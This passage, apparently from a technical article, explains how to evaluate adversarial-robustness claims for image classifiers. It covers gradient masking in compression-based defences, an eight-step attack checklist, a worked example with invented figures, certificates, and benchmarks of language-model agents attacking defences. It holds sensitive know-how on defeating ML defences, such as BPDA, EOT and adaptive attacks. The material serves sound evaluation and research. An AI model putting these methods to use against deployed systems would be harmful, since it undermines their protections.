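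The study used untargeted attacks at ε = 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Most tests used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with smaller samples for the most expensive attacks. The table gives ResNet-50 results at 4/255. The white-box attack is 10-step PGD through the real compression model. The last column shows BPDA, with a network trained to imitate the compression model on the backward pass:

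| Compression model | Realism | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | BPDA with imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.7% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | High | 61.5% | 11.8% | 24.0% |
| JPEG | Low | 70.3% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| ELIC | Low | 60.0% | 16.4% | 18.0% |
| CRDR | Low | 46.0% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| CRDR | High | 61.7% | 35.9% | 47.6% |
| MRIC | Low | 52.8% | 26.7% | – |
| MRIC | High | 63.1% | 39.0% | – |

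Hyperprior shows clear gradient masking. The white-box attack had no effect, and accuracy was still 76.9% at 16/255. Attacking the classifier while ignoring the defence worked better, lowering accuracy to 48.8% at 4/255. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random noise, accuracy hardly changed, so the real gradients were useless to the attacker.

Repeating a filter can also obstruct an attack without making the classifier more robust. Räber and colleagues had previously argued that compressing an image many times strengthens the defence. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 67.9% when the attack differentiated through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when it differentiated through one.

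### How well the realism result holds up

High-realism CRDR resisted every attack in the study better than its low-realism version did at 4/255. But the 35.9% came from an attack of only ten steps. Räber and colleagues ran longer attacks on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps at ε = 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
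| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The longest attack nearly halved the high-realism model's accuracy. It left 6.5% accuracy at 8/255 and 1.3% at 16/255. Some of the high-realism model's advantage at 4/255 comes from better clean accuracy, because the classifier recognises realistic reconstructions more easily. But the model also kept 31% of its correct answers, against 17% for the low-realism model, so clean accuracy cannot explain the whole difference.

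High realism alone doesn't guarantee robustness. HiFiC has high realism, but under the ten-step attack it was less robust than ELIC and the low-realism versions of CRDR and MRIC. Comparisons between the high- and low-realism versions of CRDR and MRIC support the claim that realism helps, but the choice of compression model seems to matter at least as much.

Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the robustness of realistic models, but acknowledge that some masking remains in CRDR. When they applied CRDR repeatedly, attacks that differentiated through fewer rounds were more effective, as had also happened with JPEG. The loss around attacked images was also about six times as variable with either version of CRDR as without it.

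At 16/255, 100 steps of white-box PGD reduced high-realism CRDR's accuracy to 2.5%, compared with 8.0% for 100 steps of BPDA, so the real gradients were evidently still useful. Räber and colleagues took their results as a sign of gradient masking at large perturbations, but their comparison is misleading because it used 100 steps for BPDA and only ten for PGD, which left 13.9% accuracy.

A stronger attack could still undermine the result at 4/255. The 400-step attack used only one loss function, and Räber and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds. They also found that gradients from a less realistic setting of CRDR sometimes worked better against the most realistic one. In a ten-step attack at 8/255, using these gradients lowered accuracy from 23.9% to 21.2%, but they did not try them in the 400-step attack. If a combined attack reduced the high-realism model's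 accuracy to that of the low-realism model, the claim that realism itself provides robustness would have little support.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Lee and Kim tested both approaches on ImageNet with 20 PGD steps at ε = 4/255. With a ResNet-50, DiffPure kept 38.7% accuracy, their own defence 42.2%, and the best adversarially trained network 39.1%. But 20 steps can be a harder test for one defence than for another. Long attacks and AutoAttack lower the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only a few points, whereas CRDR lost almost half its accuracy when the attack went from ten steps to 400.

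A better comparison uses the strongest available test of each defence, though the images then differ:

| Defence at ε = 4/255 | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% | 38.1% | 5,000 | None |
| DiffPure, majority of eight | WideResNet-50-2 | 77.0% | 29.7% | 256 | 25 seconds |
| Adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 35.0% | 5,000 | None |
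| CRDR, high realism | ResNet-50 | 62.0% | 19.2% | 5,000 | 0.015 seconds |

Adversarial training gives higher accuracy under attack in both pairs, by more than sampling error can explain. DiffPure has considerably higher clean accuracy, which might matter more where attacks are rare. The adversarially trained networks in this comparison are also fairly old. The small vision transformer that Singh and colleagues trained reached 44.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 32.8% for DiffPure on a DeiT-S of about the same size.

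Räber and colleagues measured 0.5 seconds for a ResNet-50 to classify 100 images, 2 seconds with CRDR, and over an hour with Lee and Kim's diffusion defence, though the times come from different GPUs. Purification avoids the computation needed for adversarial training but adds computation for every image classified.

Combining purification with adversarial training does not seem to help either. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network more robust. Using better gradients, Lee and Kim found that purification made one such network less robust, lowering its accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading ImageNet networks from RobustBench, and every one became less accurate, both on clean images and under attack. At 4/255, accuracy under attack fell by 3.9 to 6.0 points. They suggest that compression may discard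 details that robust networks have learned to use.

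## How to check a robustness claim

Most of the inflated accuracies in the earlier cases came from attacks that were too short, badly aimed or did not account for part of the defence. The eight steps below mostly follow the 2019 evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues, who included each check because they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaw it would have exposed. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy all of them.

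### 1. Write down the claim

"This network is robust" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the norm, ε, the attacker's knowledge or the attacker's goal. A testable claim would be that the network correctly classifies 60% of ImageNet validation images when an attacker with full access to the network can change every colour value by up to 4/255 and succeeds by causing any wrong answer.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers usually test new attacks on whether they can produce a specific wrong label, and new defences on whether they can prevent any wrong label. This is the harder test in each case. The early ImageNet papers that reported only random-target accuracy for their own defences therefore used the easier test.

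The evaluator then has to keep attacks within the limits of the claim. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack outside that limit may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not refute the paper. The defender can also keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the network. New random numbers for each image meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

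### 2. Get the code and weights

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long reimplementing the 2018 defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to release their code, the trained weights and a single command that runs the whole defence on an image. The weights should be from the network tested in the paper. When Kannan and colleagues released a different network, outsiders could break it but could not check the published 27.9%.

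Before trying anything new, the evaluator should reproduce the clean accuracy and the original robust accuracy. A mismatch may mean that the evaluator has built a different defence, as Carlini did with stochastic activation pruning. If the weights are unavailable, readers have to rely entirely on the designers' own attack, though the missing weights are not evidence that the defence fails.

### 3. Run a strong standard attack

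AutoAttack has no settings to get wrong, so it is a sensible first test for a network that always gives the same output for the same input. If accuracy falls far below the claimed figure, the claim is false and no further testing is necessary. If accuracy stays close to the claimed figure, the result is fairly reassuring for an ordinary network trained on multi-step attacks, because stronger attacks have usually lowered the accuracy of such networks by only a few more points. The same result is weak evidence for a new kind of defence.

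Some evaluations stop at AutoAttack. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 guide's advice to use adaptive attacks, a variety of attacks and convergence checks, and then reports AutoAttack at several values of ε on 1,024 images. But AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack, because it is not designed for the specific network under test.

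### 4. Vary the attack until accuracy stops falling

The evaluator should next double the number of attack steps, try several step sizes, start from at least ten random points and change the loss function. Carlini and colleagues say white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one published attack needed a million. Increasing the steps from 20 to 100 exposed a problem with logit pairing.

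If accuracy is still falling as you add attack steps, the latest figure overstates the model's robustness, and the published one probably means little. If accuracy has levelled off, the attack has converged, but it may have converged on a poor solution. For example, an attack with a gradient of zero gives the same result after 10 steps as after 10,000.

Plotting the loss at each step helps tell these cases apart, because a working attack should raise it fairly steadily. Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD on k-winners-take-all, the CIFAR-10 defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. The loss jumped up and down without a reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They concluded that the gradient described the loss only in a tiny area around each image.

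### 5. Plot accuracy against ε

Accuracy should fall as ε grows and eventually reach zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet. If accuracy levels off well above that, the attack is failing.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in networks that had no defence at all. They trained classifiers to tell marked from empty bubbles on scanned ballot papers, then attacked them with APGD. These are the accuracies of one ResNet-20 with two different losses:

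| Loss used by the attack | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Difference between the logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 64.4% at 255/255 can only mean that the attack failed.

The cause was the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found in a CIFAR-10 defence. For one marked bubble, the network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong class was about e^(−97.8), or 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computer rounded this to zero, which made the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero too. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a usable gradient. Random starts do not reliably solve the problem, because the gradient can also be zero at the new point. Using the difference between the logits as the loss avoids the rounding, because it involves no exponentials.

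A strange curve does not prove that the network is vulnerable at the claimed limit. Mahmood and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 without the ambiguous marks. Under the cross-entropy attack, it kept 100% accuracy even at 255/255, so the attack must have been broken. With the better loss, the network still kept 100% at 8/255 and 99.5% at 16/255, and fell to 0% only at 255/255, so the broken attack's results at small limits were about right.

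A normal curve of accuracy against ε can make a poor attack look strong. The attack may succeed on every image at a very large ε and still miss many adversarial examples at 4/255.

### 6. Try attacks of other kinds

If a black-box attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs improvement. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since two attacks with the same average success rate can succeed on different images.

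A good source for transfer attacks is the same network without the defence. An adversarially trained network, or several networks at once, may also work well. Even two networks with the same design can differ too much internally for the attack to transfer. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

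Gradient-free attacks use only the network's scores or, in the most restricted case, only its final label. They get around many kinds of gradient masking but may need more than 100,000 queries per image, so a short run is not a fair test. Randomised defences can also make these attacks fail. The guide suggests random search as a final sanity check, with a few hundred thousand random perturbations for each of about a hundred images. The evaluator learns little from this check unless it finds an adversarial example.

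### 7. Average over any randomness

When a defence is random, the evaluator should first run the attack with the same random draw every time. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness, average gradients over several draws with EOT, and increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.

As with DiffPure, the claim also has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence random enough to misclassify an unaltered test image 5–10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same unaltered image 50 times gives a 92% chance of at least one wrong answer. The evaluator should therefore also score unaltered images over the same number of attempts, to separate these errors from the effect of the attack.

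### 8. Design an attack for this defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, starting from why earlier attacks might have failed on it. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether this had made the results trustworthy, Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, representing a range of ideas, and reported the result of every evaluation. Almost all the teams that designed the defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of all 13 substantially, using only known techniques. Twelve of the teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

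One common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to a different defence. The Odds are Odd, for example, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and flags it as adversarial if the logits change in an unusual way. It easily catches standard attacks. PGD produces images that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that seek the smallest possible change produce images so close to a decision boundary that noise often changes the answer. The paper tested the detector against PGD with EOT, which makes the altered image more resistant to noise but leaves the network's confidence abnormally high. It claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

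Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective. They altered each picture until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, so its confidence looked normal too. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the simplest version of the detector caught 17% of the altered pictures. When they used EOT to average the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Its designers had also used EOT, but with the wrong objective.

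An adaptive attack can reduce accuracy much further than a standard one, as the evaluation of the k-winners-take-all defence shows. AutoAttack left one version of the defence with 18.50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues realised that the loss was jagged at very small scales but might have a useful slope over larger distances, so at each step of their attack they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. In 100 steps, they reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves on its own.

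They also advise keeping the attack simple. An evaluator should begin with gradient descent on the whole defence and add complications only when that fails. Complicated defences often depend on one or two parts, and attacking those parts may be enough. One of the 13 defences passed its output through log(exp(y)). This equals y in exact arithmetic but gave unstable gradients on a computer, and removing it broke the defence.

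The attack's loss must also be highest on an input that the network misclassifies, if such an input exists. Tramèr and colleagues found several evaluations whose loss did not guarantee this, so even a perfect search could have failed.

This study is strong evidence that an adaptive test in a paper is not enough to establish robustness. It does not show what share of all defences would fail, since the 13 defences were not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not show that the underlying ideas are worthless.

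### Testing the attack itself

Even after all eight steps, an attack may fail either because the defence works or because the evaluator made a mistake. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test to catch some of these mistakes. The evaluator modifies the defence so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the allowed limit, then runs the original attack on the modified version. If the attack cannot find an adversarial example, its failure on the real defence is poor evidence of robustness.

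Passing this test is less informative, because adversarial examples may be easier to find in the modified version than in the original. Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar check: removing the parts of the network meant to provide robustness and leaving the rest in place. If the attack still fails, some other component is interfering with it.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A paper claims that an ImageNet network with a filter in front of it has 60% robust accuracy against untargeted white-box attacks at ε = 4/255. The designers tested it with 20-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. The network classified 740 of these images correctly without an attack.

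The 1,000 images are only a sample, so the 60% has a margin of error. At 95% confidence it is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03

or about ±3 percentage points. This covers only the choice of images, and says nothing about whether a better attack exists. An independent evaluator therefore attacks the same 1,000 images in several other ways:

| Attack at ε = 4/255 | Images correct under this attack | Images correct under every attack so far |
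|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, one start (the original test) | 600 | 600 |
| PGD, 200 steps, one start | 591 | 588 |
| PGD, 200 steps, ten starts | 575 | 571 |
| Transfer from the network without the filter | 410 | 330 |
| Gradient-free attack | 380 | 240 |
| PGD with BPDA, 200 steps | 60 | 40 |

The longer PGD runs make little difference. The evaluator also runs the same PGD attack at 16/255, and the network still classifies 540 images correctly. This is suspicious, because the best real ImageNet networks lose accuracy much faster as ε grows. An evaluator who stopped after the third row would have missed this, reported 57%, and concluded that the claim was roughly right.

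The transfer attack uses no gradients from the defended network, yet it succeeds on far more images than PGD does, so the filter must be masking the gradients. When the evaluator uses BPDA to approximate the filter's gradients, the network still classifies only 60 images correctly.

The last column counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. In symbols, this worst-case accuracy is

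average over images x of [ min over attacks a of c(a, x) ]

where c(a, x) is 1 if the network is right about image x under attack a and 0 if it is wrong. Before the evaluator tried BPDA, the best single attack had left 38% accuracy, but only 24% of the images had survived all the attacks. In practice the gap is often small, according to Carlini and colleagues, because one strong attack usually finds nearly everything that the others do. It is large here because several weak attacks succeeded on different images.

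The evaluator should report 4% accuracy, with a sampling error of about ±1.2 points, and describe it as an upper bound. Sampling error cannot explain the difference from the original claim, because the network fails on at least 560 of the 600 images on which it was supposedly robust, and the evaluator can show an adversarial example for each one.

### Certificates

Certificates can provide a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, which attacks cannot. This bound is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that provably have no allowed adversarial example. If that share is 30% and the best attack leaves 45% of the images correctly classified, worst-case accuracy is between 30% and 45%.

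Randomised smoothing is a way to certify large networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed length is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Since p has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee also carries a small chance of error.

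An ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.16 is much weaker than it may sound against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most ImageNet tests. Changing every pixel value in a 224×224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, so the certificate covers such uniform changes only up to about 0.76/255. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that certificates could guarantee a small amount of robustness on ImageNet, but that the best uncertified defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better. They also point out that a certificate covers only the images someone has checked, so it guarantees nothing about new images.

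### Who will do the testing?

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-evaluated earlier defences. Re-evaluation takes expertise, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate it, since no single attack would have broken all 13 defences they studied. Language-model agents are a test of that view, because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

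*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents attack defences. An earlier version (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 from a self-study course that were rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent gets the code, a working version of the defence, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of those images. The limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy.

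| Agent | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two models appeared in the March version and the last two in the July version. All of them found real code much harder than the tidy course exercises, and success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on real defences.

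The March agent worked in four stages: get the defence running, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running, made 22 differentiable, completed the FGSM stage on 13 and completed the PGD stage on 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, mainly because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Agents that reached the last stage with a misleading gradient never correctly identified how to fix it, which is the part of the job that most needs an adaptive attack.

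The benchmark's 37% is not the share of false robustness claims that the agents exposed, because a defence with an honest but modest claim can count as broken, and a network that really is robust counts against the agent. An agent's failure to break a defence is also no evidence that the defence works. The attacks were cheap, though, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the March tests.

These scores are well over a year old, and newer agents are probably better at the task. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods on language models.

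### A quick way to rank models

Someone comparing dozens of networks may not want to run a full attack on each. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much faster test, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA). It computes one gradient for each of a few unlabelled pictures, finds where that gradient changes most sharply, and compares those places with the edges in the picture. The idea is that robust networks tend to be sensitive to the outlines of objects, while the sensitivity of less robust networks is more scattered.

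Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 image classifiers and vision-language models. They checked whether it ranked each pair of comparable models in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack. On public images unrelated to the models' tasks, the rankings agreed for 83.72% of pairs on average, compared with about 50% for random ordering. Agreement was 85.36% when they adjusted SGA using models whose order they already knew. SGA ranked 14 ImageNet networks in 18.2 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test a single network on 1,000 images.

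At 84% agreement, SGA would put about 15 of the 91 pairs among 14 networks in the wrong order. That may be good enough for deciding which networks to attack first, but not for checking a claim, because the score does not estimate robust accuracy and Wang and colleagues have no proof that it must track robustness. They also restrict comparisons to models with the same task, norm and perturbation limit.

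SGA depends on the network's gradients, so a defence that masks them could plausibly receive a misleading score. If the masking also weakened PGD and AutoAttack, their results could agree with SGA's and still be misleading.
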